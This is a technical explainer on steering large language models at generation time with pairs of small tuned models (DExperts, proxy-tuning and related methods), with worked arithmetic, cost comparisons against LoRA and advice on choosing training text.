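# Steering large language models with small models tuned on desirable and undesirable text

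## How two small models steer a large one

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word or part of a word that could come next. Developers usually change a model's behavior by training it further, which alters its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Few researchers can afford to do this with the largest models, and if a company keeps a model's weights private, nobody outside the company can train it further.

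Steering with small models changes a large model's output without changing its weights. A developer tunes one small model on text with a wanted property, such as a friendly tone, and pairs it with a second small model that lacks the property or has the opposite one. Each time the large model predicts the next word, a program subtracts the second small model's prediction from the first's and adds the difference to the large model's prediction. This shifts the resulting text towards the wanted property.

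Researchers used this arithmetic in machine translation in 2019. In 2021 a group at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI used it to make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, less toxic. Since 2023 researchers have also used it to imitate the training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant.

### Predicting the next token

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A tutorial, *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), uses a vocabulary of 32,000. For every token in the vocabulary the model computes a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total:

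P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over all tokens u in the vocabulary. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. A program then picks one token at random according to these probabilities (this is called sampling), appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

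The weights come from training, which normally has two stages. In pretraining, a developer runs the model over a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. If the text contains the sentence about the quick brown fox, the model should learn to rank "jumps" highest after "fox", and "over" highest after "jumps". *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) defines the quantity to minimise as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true next token, summed over all predictions.

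According to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a pretrained model can be adapted by fine-tuning or by prompting, which means putting instructions in its input. In its simplest form, fine-tuning repeats pretraining with the same objective on a much smaller and better set of texts. Chat models such as Meta's Llama 2 Chat are trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Fine-tuning the large model itself is called direct tuning, and it is the standard against which steering is judged.

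### The formula and an example

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, gave the method its usual form. Write z for the large model's logits, z⁺ for those of the small model with the wanted behaviour (the expert) and z⁻ for those of the other small model (the anti-expert). All three models read the same text so far. The next token then comes from the distribution

softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

The shift is the difference z⁺ − z⁻, recomputed for each token the large model generates. The number α sets the strength of the shift. At 0 the large model is unchanged, and larger values steer it more strongly. Because the subtraction is done separately for each token in the vocabulary, the models must share a vocabulary, but they can differ in size and architecture.

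The same rule in terms of probabilities is

steered probability ∝ P · (P⁺/P⁻)^α

where ∝ means "proportional to", so that a final division makes the probabilities add up to one. The two forms agree because the exponential turns sums into products. Each exp(z) equals the model's probability times a constant that is the same for every token, and the final division removes all such constants.

Suppose the text so far is "The room was", and only three tokens can come next. The expert was tuned on favourable hotel reviews and the anti-expert on hostile ones. The numbers are invented.

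| | awful | lovely | quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, P | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Expert, P⁺ | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Anti-expert, P⁻ | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Ratio P⁺/P⁻ | 0.17 | 3 | 1.5 |
| P times the ratio | 0.083 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 0.065 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Steered, α = 2 | 0.004 | 0.85 | 0.14 |

The three products in the fifth row add up to 1.283, and dividing each by that total gives the row for α = 1. The probability of "awful" falls from one in two to about one in fifteen. At α = 2 the ratios are squared, and the probability of "awful" falls almost to zero. "Quiet" has a ratio above one and gains a little at α = 1, but at α = 2 it drops below its starting probability, because "lovely" grows faster and the probabilities must add up to one.

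In practice, the shifts depend on context, which is the main reason to compute them with language models. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". A model tuned on toxic comments gives more weight to "her" than to "his" as the next word. Neither word is offensive, so a list of banned words would contain neither, but "her" leads towards a description of violence.

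DExperts is short for "decoding-time experts", decoding being the step at which a program picks tokens. Liu and colleagues describe the formula as a product of experts, a term from Hinton's *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (2002), which proposed combining several probability models by multiplying their distributions and renormalising. The more familiar method is a mixture, which averages the distributions. In the hotel example, an even average of the large model and the expert would leave "awful" at 0.3. In a product, a low probability from a single factor is enough to keep a token's probability low. Hinton's example for language is a set of experts that each enforce one rule of grammar, such as tense agreement or subject-verb agreement, so that a sentence must satisfy all of them to get a high probability.

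An anti-expert can be part of a product even though it divides where the others multiply. Hinton notes that a factor only has to be positive and need not be a probability, so the ratio P⁺/P⁻ qualifies. A product can also be sharper than any of its members. For example, "lovely" ends at 0.70 although no model in the table gave it more than 0.6. And a product can fit the data well even when each factor wastes probability on bad candidates, as long as different factors waste it on different candidates. This is some reason to expect that a small model with patchy knowledge could still guide a large one. Hinton's main difficulty was that products are hard to sample from, since renormalising means summing over every possible data point. For a single token, the sum covers only the vocabulary and can be computed directly.

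### Two kinds of small pair

The expert and the anti-expert together form the small pair, and there are two common ways to make one.

DExperts tunes both small models, on opposite kinds of text. To reduce toxicity, Liu and colleagues tuned one copy of GPT-2, the anti-expert, on online comments that human annotators had marked as toxic, and another, the expert, on comments that no annotator had marked. To control sentiment, they used positive and negative film reviews. The non-toxic expert matters because both models learn the general habits of online comments, and subtracting one from the other cancels these habits and leaves mostly the toxicity. Liu and colleagues state that this expert is not free of social bias; its purpose is to model the same domain as the anti-expert, which makes the contrast cleaner.

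The other kind of pair consists of a tuned small model and the same model before tuning. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, call the difference between the two a "behavior delta" and the method emulated fine-tuning. Their standard case, in Meta's Llama 2 family (the numbers count parameters, in billions), is

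Llama 2 base 70B + (Llama 2 chat 7B − Llama 2 base 7B)

In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) used the same sum, which they called proxy-tuning, and fixed the strength at 1 in their main experiments. Mitchell and colleagues mostly wanted to find out what models gain from each stage of training, while Liu and colleagues used standard benchmarks to measure how well the sum replaces direct tuning.

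Here the anti-expert was not tuned on undesirable text. It is called an anti-expert only because the formula subtracts its output. The shift is also broader than in DExperts, since it includes everything that tuning changed in the small model. For a chat model, that includes answering questions instead of continuing them, using a certain tone, and refusing some requests. The developer needs only one tuned small model, often one that someone else has published, and does not need to collect unwanted text.

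Mitchell and colleagues give an example in which a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small chat model puts its probability on cities but does not favour the right one. The small untuned model spreads its probability over cities and his year of birth. Dividing the small chat model's probabilities by the small untuned model's gives a ratio that favours places over dates. The large untuned model favours correct facts, but not only ones that answer the question. Multiplying its probabilities by the ratio makes it predict the correct city.

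### Two readings of the sum

With a tuned-and-untuned pair at strength 1, the terms can be grouped in two ways:

z + (z⁺ − z⁻) = z⁺ + (z − z⁻)

The two sides are equal. The left side is the large model plus the effect of tuning, learned at small scale, and the right side is the small tuned model plus whatever a larger pretraining run adds. In the hotel example, if we treat the anti-expert as the untuned small model, P/P⁻ is 0.83, 1.5 and 1. Multiplying these by the expert's 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 gives 0.083, 0.9 and 0.3, as before.

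The two groupings suggest different reasons why steering might fail, though. On the first, steering should work if tuning would have changed the large model's predictions in roughly the way it changed the small one's. On the second, steering should be worthwhile only if the large model can add something the small expert lacks. In Liu and colleagues' proxy-tuning experiments, the steered model usually did no better on programming tasks than the small code model alone. They use the second grouping to explain this, suggesting that more general pretraining may be of little help to a model already specialised in code.

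The second reading fits DExperts less well. When the anti-expert is tuned on toxic comments, z − z⁻ reflects differences in both model size and training text, so it no longer isolates the benefit of larger pretraining.

### Earlier and neighbouring methods

The formula is older than DExperts. In *Domain Differential Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dou, Wang and colleagues (2019) adapted translation systems trained on one kind of text, such as law, to another, such as medicine, without any translated medical examples. They trained one language model on medical text and one on legal text, and added β times the difference of their log-probabilities to the translator's. From German to English, adding the medical language model alone raised the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with reference translations) from 13.60 to 13.74, while adding the difference raised it to 16.39. This is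 good early evidence that subtracting the legal model's log-probabilities helps. The method had trouble with word pieces that never occurred in the translator's own training data. For example, when translating a question about why the drug Abilify had been approved, the steered system left out the drug's name.

In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) arrived at a similar method starting from classification. They wanted to know how likely the text would be to belong to the desired class if each candidate token came next. An ordinary classifier would need a separate run for each token in the vocabulary, so they instead trained one small language model that takes a label, such as "positive" or "negative", along with the text. Running it once with each label gives every token's probability under both labels, and Bayes' rule converts these into class probabilities. They then raised the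 desired class's probability for each token to a chosen power and multiplied the large model's probability for that token by the result.

For the first token of a text, with both classes equally likely beforehand, the class probability is P⁺/(P⁺ + P⁻). In the hotel example, this gives 0.14, 0.75 and 0.6, and at a power of 1 the steered distribution is about (0.17, 0.54, 0.29), a smaller shift than DExperts gives at α = 1. In the plain form of Bayes' rule, the class probability depends on all the text so far, so once a passage is clearly positive, nearly every next token gets a class probability close to 1 and the steering fades. The DExperts ratio depends only on the next token's probabilities and has no upper limit, so its steering doesn't fade in this way. In practice, Krause and colleagues adjust for the length of the text and use powers above 1. Liu and colleagues later reported that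 they steered GPT-2 more effectively by adding the models' predictions directly than by using class probabilities.

GeDi also showed that the contrast can transfer a property from one domain to another. A small model trained on film reviews tended to turn any prompt into a film review when writing on its own. When it guided GPT-2, it could make passages of fiction more positive or more negative while keeping them recognisable as fiction, because words like "cinematic" are likely under both labels, so their effects largely cancel. The guided model took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 for GPT-2 XL alone and 3.116 for PPLM, an earlier method that adjusts the large model's internal states with gradients from a classifier.

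Contrastive decoding needs no tuning. In *Contrastive Decoding*, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) subtracted the log-probabilities of a small untuned model from those of a large one and searched for the text with the largest difference. (They call the large model the "expert" and the small one the "amateur", so their "expert" corresponds to the model that DExperts steers.) They reasoned that small models are more prone than large ones to faults such as repetition and drifting off topic, so they penalised whatever the small model strongly favoured. Human raters preferred the result for coherence 2.6 times as often as text from nucleus sampling, a standard method that samples only from the most probable tokens.

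Scoring tokens only by the difference between the two models can favor very unlikely tokens. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the string "NetMessage" has a probability of three in a billion under the large model but gets the highest score, because it is tens of thousands of times less likely under the small one. They therefore discard every token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability under the large model. In DExperts, Liu and colleagues had similarly cut the large model's candidates down to its most probable tokens before adding the shift, so that even a very large ratio cannot bring back a token from outside that set.

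A later version of contrastive decoding, which *Speculative Contrastive Decoding* (2023) attributes to O'Brien and Lewis, scores tokens by (1 + β)z − βz⁻, where z are the large model's logits and z⁻ are the small model's. This equals z + β(z − z⁻), which is the steering formula with the large model also used as the expert. Liu and colleagues had tried the same arrangement in 2021 with a toxic anti-expert, for cases where no clean text is available.

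### Is it cheaper, and is it as good?

The formula alone doesn't settle whether to steer a model or tune it directly. Training a 7-billion-parameter model takes far less compute than training one with 70 billion. But direct tuning is done only once, while steering requires two extra runs of a small model for every token, for as long as the system is in use. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) object even to the compute needed to train the small models, and replace them with a fixed table that scores each token by how typical it is of the wanted text. The table takes much less compute, but it gives a token such as "her" the same score whatever the prompt.

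The large model tuned directly on the same data is a fairer baseline for quality than the untuned large model, which is easy to beat. The small expert alone should also be a baseline, because if it does as well as the steered system, there is no reason to run the large model.

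## What it costs compared with tuning the large model

Whether steering saves computation overall depends mainly on how small the small models are and how much text the system will handle.

### Training time

In the DExperts experiments, Liu and colleagues tuned their toxic and non-toxic models on a single Quadro 6000, a graphics card for workstations. One pass through the comments took:

| GPT-2 version | Parameters | Toxic comments | Non-toxic comments |
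|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 124 million | 18 min | 2 h 45 min |
| Medium | 355 million | 47 min | 7 h 6 min |
| Large | 774 million | 1 h 37 min | 14 h 35 min |

The non-toxic comments contain about nine times as many tokens as the toxic ones (92 million versus 10 million), and tuning on them took about nine times as long. Time also grows with model size, though slightly less than proportionally. GPT-2 Large has six times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small and took just over five times as long to tune. Tuning a sentiment model on fewer than 5,000 positive or negative film reviews took about half a minute for GPT-2 Small and three minutes for GPT-2 Large.

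Liu and colleagues were steering GPT-2 Large, so using a tuned pair of the same size saved no training time. They had to tune two copies of the model, which took 16 hours in total, while direct tuning requires only one. Tuning the small pair took about three hours.

The possible saving is greater with larger models. In their proxy-tuning experiments, Liu and colleagues compared full tuning of a 7-billion-parameter expert with tuning the large model through LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheaper kind of direct tuning. LoRA freezes the original weights and adds to a weight matrix W the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

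W′ = W + BA

Training changes only B and A, which together form an adapter. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it holds 64 million numbers. At a rank of 64, B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows, so the two hold about one million numbers.

Liu and colleagues ran all the jobs below on the same four A100s, data-centre GPUs with 80 GB of memory each.

| Model and method | Arithmetic problems (GSM) | Trivia questions (TriviaQA) |
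|---|---|---|
| 7B, full tuning | 2 h 35 min | 30 h 11 min |
| 13B, LoRA | 3 h 49 min | 33 h 55 min |
| 70B, LoRA | 39 h 20 min | 459 h 6 min |

For a 13B model, tuning the small expert instead saves about an hour on the arithmetic problems and a tenth of the time on the trivia questions, which is hardly a reason to choose steering. For a 70B model it is fifteen times faster, and the longest LoRA job took 19 days. (LoRA also gave more accurate answers than proxy-tuning in three of the four comparisons, so the extra time bought something.)

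### Memory

Many developers can't tune a 70B model in full because their hardware doesn't have enough memory. In the common 16-bit format, each weight takes two bytes, so a 7B model takes up 14 GB and a 70B model 140 GB. Full tuning with Adam, the usual training algorithm, also requires storing a gradient and two running averages for each weight. At two bytes per value, the total comes to 56 GB for a 7B model and 560 GB for a 70B model. Many set-ups use more because they store the averages at higher precision, and the intermediate results of each training step also take up memory.

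Four A100s have 320 GB of memory, enough to fully tune a 7B model but not a 70B one. Liu and colleagues therefore tuned the 70B model on 256 of Google's TPU v3 chips. LoRA could run on the four A100s because it needs gradients and optimizer averages only for the adapter, but the developer still has to load all 140 GB of frozen weights.

Steering needs extra memory when the system is in use. A 70B model and a pair of 7B models have 84 billion parameters in total, which take up 168 GB, 20% more than the large model alone. Adding the same pair to a 13B model raises the total from 26 GB to 54 GB.

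Steering a large model with a pair of small models requires only one large model in memory. Mitchell and colleagues used Falcon models, the largest of which has 180B parameters. Eight A100s could hold one 180B model in 16-bit format but not two, so they could steer the 180B model with a 7B pair at that precision. To do the reverse, steering a 7B model with the difference between two 180B models, they had to compress the large models to 8 bits per weight.

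### Time per token

In the DExperts tests, GPT-2 Large took 0.094 seconds to write a continuation of up to 20 tokens, with or without direct tuning. Steering raised this to 0.186 seconds with the small pair, 0.240 with the medium pair and 0.334 with the large pair. PPLM, a gradient-based method, took 25.39 seconds. DExperts is fast for a method that acts during generation, but it takes two to three and a half times as long as the directly tuned model.

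The two small models doubled the time although they added only a third to the number of parameters. This is probably because the three models ran one after another, and each layer takes some fixed time on a GPU, however small the layer is.

The proxy-tuning tests show the same pattern at a larger scale. Liu and colleagues measured how many seconds per answer directly tuned Llama 2 models and steered ones took, running the 13B systems on one A100 and the 70B systems on five.

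| Prompt and answer length (tokens) | 13B, tuned | 13B, steered | 70B, tuned | 70B, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 512 | 16.4 | 41.6 | 55.7 | 88.2 |
| 512 and 8 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 1.26 | 1.79 |
| 8 and 8 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.40 |

Steering slowed the 13B model by a factor of about 2.4 and the 70B model by about 1.5, compared with the 2.1 and 1.2 expected from parameter counts alone. Liu and colleagues attribute most of the slowdown to running the models in sequence. They propose putting each model on its own GPU, so that all three process the same text at once and exchange their logits before the program picks a token. A pilot version took about as long as a directly tuned model but used three GPUs instead of one.

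Steering only the tokens that need it might also save compute. On four benchmarks, proxy-tuning changed the 13B model's most likely token at only 14% to 25% of positions, most often near the start of an answer. But Liu and colleagues report that steering just the first few tokens has limited effect, because the untuned model tends to fall into endless repetition once the steering stops. A better rule would have to predict which later tokens need steering without running the small models.

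### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding speeds up a large model by having a small one draft text for it to check. The large model can check eight drafted tokens in one run, because a single run gives its predictions at every position. Writing those tokens itself would take eight runs, since each token depends on the ones before it.

Mitchell and colleagues adapted the technique to steering, with the expert as the drafter:

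1. The expert writes a block of tokens on its own, for example eight.
2. The large model and the anti-expert each read the whole block in one run.
3. The program now has all three models' predictions at every position, so it can compute the steered distribution and draw a token from it at each one.
4. If these tokens match the draft, the program keeps the block and the expert starts another.
5. If they differ somewhere, the program goes back to the last token that matched, and the expert continues from there. If even the first token differs, the program uses the one drawn from the steered distribution, so that every round adds at least one token.

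Suppose the question is where Yo-Yo Ma was born and the expert drafts "He was born in Beijing". The steered distribution gives the same first four words but "Paris" for the city. The program keeps those four words after a single run of the large model, then needs another round to get "Paris".

The resulting text is the same as without drafting, so the only question is how often drafts survive. Mitchell and colleagues found that the expert's predictions were close to the steered ones for most tokens and far from them for a few. In an answer about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, for example, the two differed noticeably at the number of calories and at one other word. Here are the speeds, in tokens per second, for Llama 2 70B steered by a 7B pair:

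| Block size | No drafting | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 6.0 | 9.2 | 12.5 | 13.8 | 12.1 |
| Requests for explanations | 6.1 | 9.5 | 13.2 | 15.1 | 14.2 |

Blocks of eight worked best, at 2.3 to 2.5 times the original speed. Longer blocks waste more drafting whenever an early token fails.

On the requests for explanations, the 70B chat model alone produced 9.3 tokens per second without drafting, so steering without drafting was about 1.5 times slower. This agrees with the proxy-tuning measurements. Steering with drafting was faster than the 70B model alone without drafting, but that comparison is unfair because an operator can also speed up a directly tuned 70B model by using the 7B chat model as its drafter.

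If both systems use drafting, the difference between them may be small. The directly tuned system already has the 7B chat model in memory and runs it for every token. Steering adds only the anti-expert, which processes each block in a single run. Mitchell and colleagues did not time a directly tuned model with drafting, so the size of the difference is unknown. It also depends on which system accepts more of the drafts.

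### When the saving runs out

Counting arithmetic operations gives a rough estimate of how long a steered system requires less total computation than tuning the large model and running it.

Running a model with N parameters on one token takes about 2N operations, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) uses this estimate, which leaves out the operations needed to attend to earlier text. Training takes about 6N operations per token: 2N to run the model, 2N to pass the error back through its layers, and 2N to work out how each weight should change. LoRA skips the last step for the frozen weights, so it takes about 4N, plus a little for the adapter. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), of the model-hosting company Baseten, use the same 6N and 4N figures in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. *LoRA Is Slower Than You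 Think* (2025) gets the same 3:2 ratio by counting the operations in a single layer.

Now take a 70B model, a 7B pair with an untuned anti-expert, and D tokens of training text. In billions of operations:

- Full tuning of the 70B model costs 6 × 70 × D = 420D.
- LoRA on the 70B model costs 4 × 70 × D = 280D.
- Full tuning of the 7B expert costs 6 × 7 × D = 42D.
- Running the pair costs an extra 2 × (7 + 7) = 28 for every token the system processes.

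Training for steering takes 378D less compute than fully tuning the large model, where D is the number of training tokens. Steering then adds 28 per token processed, so it uses less compute overall until the system has processed 13.5 times as much text as the developer trained on. Compared with LoRA, steering saves 238D in training and uses less compute overall up to 8.5 times the training text.

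If the large model is R times the size of each small one, steering uses less total compute than full tuning until the steered model has processed 1.5(R − 1) times as much text as was used for training. Compared with LoRA, the limit is R − 1.5 times the training text.

| Large model and pair | Compared with full tuning | Compared with LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 13B with a 7B pair | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 70B with a 7B pair | 13.5 | 8.5 |
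| 70B with a 1B pair | 103.5 | 68.5 |

Prompts count towards these totals, since the small models have to process them too. A customer support dataset that O'Neill and colleagues used has 5,000 training examples, averaging about 5,500 input tokens and 170 answer tokens. If real requests resemble the training examples and the developer trains on each example once, a 7B pair on a 70B model loses its advantage over LoRA after 8.5 × 5,000 = 42,500 requests. A service with a thousand requests a day would reach that number in six weeks.

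Measured times are much less favourable to steering. On the arithmetic problems, Liu and colleagues tuned the 7B expert in 36 hours 45 minutes less than the 70B model with LoRA, both on four A100s, saving 147 GPU-hours. But each 512-token answer took 32 seconds longer with steering on five A100s, which cancels the saving after about 3,300 answers, or about 700 for a 13B large model.

The two estimates differ so much because a GPU processes many training tokens in parallel but generates an answer one token at a time, which leaves most of its capacity idle. Liu and colleagues timed one answer at a time. A busy service handles many requests together and makes better use of each GPU, so it should fall between the two estimates. Steering also saves more training time than the operation count implies. By that count, LoRA at 70B should take about seven times as long as full tuning at 7B, but it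 took fifteen times as long.

A developer without the hardware to train a 70B model can't do so, even if it would take less compute in the long run. Developers also rarely get the settings right on the first attempt. With ten training runs instead of one, the saving over LoRA lasts for 85 times the amount of text in the training set, rather than 8.5 times. The figure of 6N also assumes training on fixed text. Reinforcement learning takes more compute because the model has to generate text as it trains, which also favours training at small scale.

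Reusing a pair on several large models, as Liu and colleagues did when they steered both the 13B and the 70B Llama 2 with the same 7B pair, saves little additional computation. If one pair steers three 70B models, each model's share of the computation for tuning the expert falls to a third, but that computation was already small. Steering then uses less total computation than full tuning until each model has processed 14.5 times as much text as was used for training, instead of 13.5 times. Reuse mainly saves the work of setting up and checking a new training run whenever a better large model with the same vocabulary comes out.

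Experts made from the same small model can share an anti-expert, which reduces the number of small-model runs needed to combine several properties. Mitchell and colleagues tuned one 7B expert to be helpful and another to be harmless, and mixed their shifts in different proportions while steering a 70B model. This takes three small runs per token, or 30% more operations than the large model alone. An operator can change the balance between the two properties for each request, whereas direct tuning fixes it during training.

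### Replacing the pair with one model

*Portable Reward Tuning* (Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) removes one of the two extra runs by training a single small network whose output is the shift.

Training uses a frozen small pretrained model and a second network that starts as a copy of it. For each training token, the program adds the network's output r to the log-probabilities of the frozen model:

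softmax(log P⁻ + r)

Training then adjusts the network so that this combined distribution gives the correct token a higher probability, as in ordinary fine-tuning. The frozen model supplies what it learned in pretraining, so the network learns only what is missing. Afterwards the developer discards the frozen model and adds the network's output, r, to the logits of any large model with the same vocabulary. Chijiwa and colleagues call the network a reward model because its output can be read as a score for each possible next token.

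Training takes a little longer because the frozen model has to run as well. In tests on two image classifiers, each training step took 21% and 30% longer than in ordinary fine-tuning and used 2% more memory. The predicted increase, based on the operation count, is a third (8N instead of 6N). But running one small network instead of a pair halves the compute added at run time. With a 7B network steering a 70B model, total compute stays below that of full tuning until the model has processed 26 times as much text as was used for training, and below that of LoRA until it has processed 16 times as much. Both limits are about twice as high as with a pair.

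Chijiwa and colleagues report the following times per token for language models:

| Large and small models | Large model alone | With a pair | With one network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B and 7B | 26.0 ms | 39.8 ms | 27.8 ms |
| Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 1B | 17.1 ms | 24.4 ms | 22.7 ms |

In the first row, a 7B network adds 54% to the operations of a 13B model, but the time rose by only 7%, probably because the two ran at least partly in parallel. In the second row, the time saved compared with a pair is 1.7 milliseconds, about the same as the variation between measurements. The saving in operations is certain, but the saving in time seems to depend on the hardware and the model sizes.

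Accuracy on arithmetic and instruction-following was comparable to that of a pair of models. On a programming benchmark, the method lowered the scores of two larger Falcon 3 models. Chijiwa and colleagues attribute this to the 1B model they trained, which had barely improved at programming, so its output was mostly noise to the larger models.

The method also lacks one advantage of proxy-tuning, because a developer has to train the network specially instead of using a published chat model as it is.

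### The present cost of LoRA

Most developers can't fully tune a very large model, so their practical alternative to steering is usually LoRA. Its main weakness used to be doubt about its quality, which recent results have reduced. O'Neill and colleagues compared LoRA with full tuning on nine models of 0.6B to 32B parameters and four datasets from Baseten's customers. Full tuning reached an equal or lower loss on held-out text in all 72 comparisons, but the differences were small. LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full tuning's improvement while training 3% to 13% as many parameters. On the customers' own evaluations, LoRA matched or outperformed full tuning.

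Baseten sells services of this kind. It had also revised the training texts until they passed the same evaluations, so those scores measure how well the models fit the task and give little evidence of their quality elsewhere. O'Neill and colleagues also found that LoRA falls further behind full tuning as models grow, though on a 235B model the difference in loss was still very small.

LoRA reliably saves memory, but it saves less computation than the ratio of 4N to 6N suggests. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) describes a test in which a 0.6B model learned a reasoning task in stages of growing length. With LoRA, the model reached the final stage using 85% to 95% of the computation of full tuning, because it needed more training steps. The test used one small model with a single run per setting. If the same held at 70B, the saving from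 a 7B pair would last for 11 to 13 times the training text instead of 8.5. O'Neill and colleagues found that a training step took almost the same time with LoRA as with full tuning, despite the lower operation count.

Finding good training settings takes extra work. According to *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a review of the literature, LoRA is more sensitive than full tuning to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. But in Baseten's results, a single learning rate of 0.001 was close to the best for every model from 0.6B to 32B, so a developer can skip most of the search.

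LoRA has a clear advantage once training is over. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the developer can add it to the original weights, and the model then runs exactly as fast as before. The developer can also keep the adapter separate and switch it off or swap it between requests, with only one copy of the large model in memory. A separate adapter adds work per token roughly in proportion to its size. An adapter 3% the size of a 70B model has about 2 billion parameters and adds about 3% to the operations, compared with 20% for a pair of 7B models.

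The difference grows with the number of behaviours a service offers. Twenty adapters of this size would have 42 billion parameters, while twenty 7B experts and a shared anti-expert would have 147 billion, twice as many as the large model. With 1B models instead, the total would be 21 billion, fewer than the adapters have, so steering can compete with LoRA on memory if very small experts are good enough.

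## Choosing the text and training the small models

Tuning a pair of small models takes little compute, so most of the effort goes into choosing the text. The developer needs two collections that differ in the desired property and in as little else as possible, because the subtraction passes every difference between the two small models on to the large one.

### From an attribute to a small pair

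The developer starts by defining the attribute, because steering with a loose definition can change more than intended. Liu and colleagues used their DExperts sentiment pair to steer a model that rewrites sentences. When steered towards negative sentiment, the model turned a sentence praising oat milk into "Oatmilk is toxic and bad for the environment." Hostile reviews differ from favourable ones in both claims and tone, so a pair tuned on them changes both. To change only the tone, a developer needs texts that state the same facts in different tones.

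For toxicity, Liu and colleagues used online comments from a public competition run by Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its annotators had marked it as toxic, and as non-toxic if none had. Comments that only a minority had marked went into neither set. This makes the two sets more distinct, but it leaves few borderline cases for training the anti-expert. For sentiment, they used film reviews that people had rated from 1 to 5. They counted 4 and 5 as positive and 1 and 2 as negative, and left out reviews rated 3.

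| Text | Items | Tokens | Passes in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 159,782 | 10.3 million | 1 |
| Non-toxic comments | 1,401,762 | 91.9 million | 1 |
| Positive reviews | 4,963 | 116,480 | 3 |
| Negative reviews | 4,650 | 108,800 | 3 |

The developer should keep some of the text out of training to see when a small model stops learning the attribute and starts memorising sentences. In *Towards Resource Efficient and Interpretable Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Tong, Zemour and colleagues (2024) held back 10% of the sentences they used to reduce stereotypes. The final test should use text from a different source. When Tong and colleagues tuned on StereoSet, a collection of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, their results held up on every bias measure except the one computed from StereoSet. Liu and colleagues' sentiment scores have a related weakness, because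 the classifier that produced them was trained on the same collection of film reviews as the small models.

Liu and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning. They cut the text into blocks of 128 tokens and updated the weights after every 512 blocks. They used the Adam algorithm with no weight decay and a learning rate that started at 0.00005 and fell linearly. With these settings, the non-toxic model gets about 1,400 updates, the toxic one about 157, and each sentiment model only a few.

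Before combining the models, the developer should run each one alone, though an expert that looks weak alone can still be useful in a pair. Liu and colleagues generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts and scored them with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier. They then took the highest score for each prompt and averaged these. GPT-2 Large scored 0.527 and the non-toxic expert alone scored 0.485, but steering with the expert and anti-expert together lowered the score to 0.314.

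Running the models alone is a better way to find side effects. The positive film-review model gave positive continuations to 44% of negative prompts, more than the steered system's 36%, but it tended to turn every text towards films. Its perplexity was 64, compared with 46 for the steered system. (Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a reference language model, here GPT-2 XL. It is a rough measure of fluency, and lower is better.)

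### Why both models need the same kind of text

A simplified calculation shows why the film talk mostly disappears in the pair. Suppose that tuning changes a small model's logits in two ways that add up: d for the kind of text and a for the attribute. If b stands for the logits before tuning, then

z⁺ = b + d + a⁺

z⁻ = b + d + a⁻

z⁺ − z⁻ = a⁺ − a⁻

Suppose tuning on film reviews raises the logit of "film" by 3 in both the expert and the anti-expert, but raises the logit of "wonderful" by 1 in the expert and lowers it by 1 in the anti-expert. The shift is then 0 for "film" and 2 for "wonderful". With an untuned anti-expert, the shift would be 3 for "film" and 1 for "wonderful". Relative to words with no shift, the large model would then become about 20 times as likely to say "film" and less than three times as likely to say "wonderful".

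The effects don't add up so neatly in real models, but a developer can use the same reasoning to decide which features of the two collections to match. If the wanted texts are longer, newer or from a different website than the unwanted ones, the shift will include length, date or website style. The collections needn't be the same size; Liu and colleagues used nine non-toxic comments for every toxic one.

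Desirable and undesirable text are hard to match even when the data is carefully built. Tong and colleagues used Reddit sentences in which the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped versions swap groups and attributes. The examples they print for race call black men dangerous in one sentence and black people "awesome" in the other. These sentences differ in friendliness as well as in stereotype, so a pair of small models tuned on them may learn to praise people rather than to judge groups alike.

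### How much text, and which small models

Liu and colleagues tested how much text the method needs by tuning pairs of GPT-2 Large models on five amounts, from 40,960 to 10.24 million tokens. Even the smallest amount, about 650 comments and three minutes of tuning, lowered toxicity to roughly the level of GeDi, the strongest earlier method they compared, which had a toxicity score of 0.363. More text lowered it further. Tong and colleagues used only about 500 sentences on each side for gender and race, and nearly 1,000 for religion.

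A pretrained model has seen these properties many times, so it probably has little to learn about them from tuning. The same isn't true of a skill that the small model lacks, as Chijiwa and colleagues found with programming and their 1B model.

Liu and colleagues also varied the size of the models in the pair and, separately, removed the expert. In all of these tests the large model was GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters.

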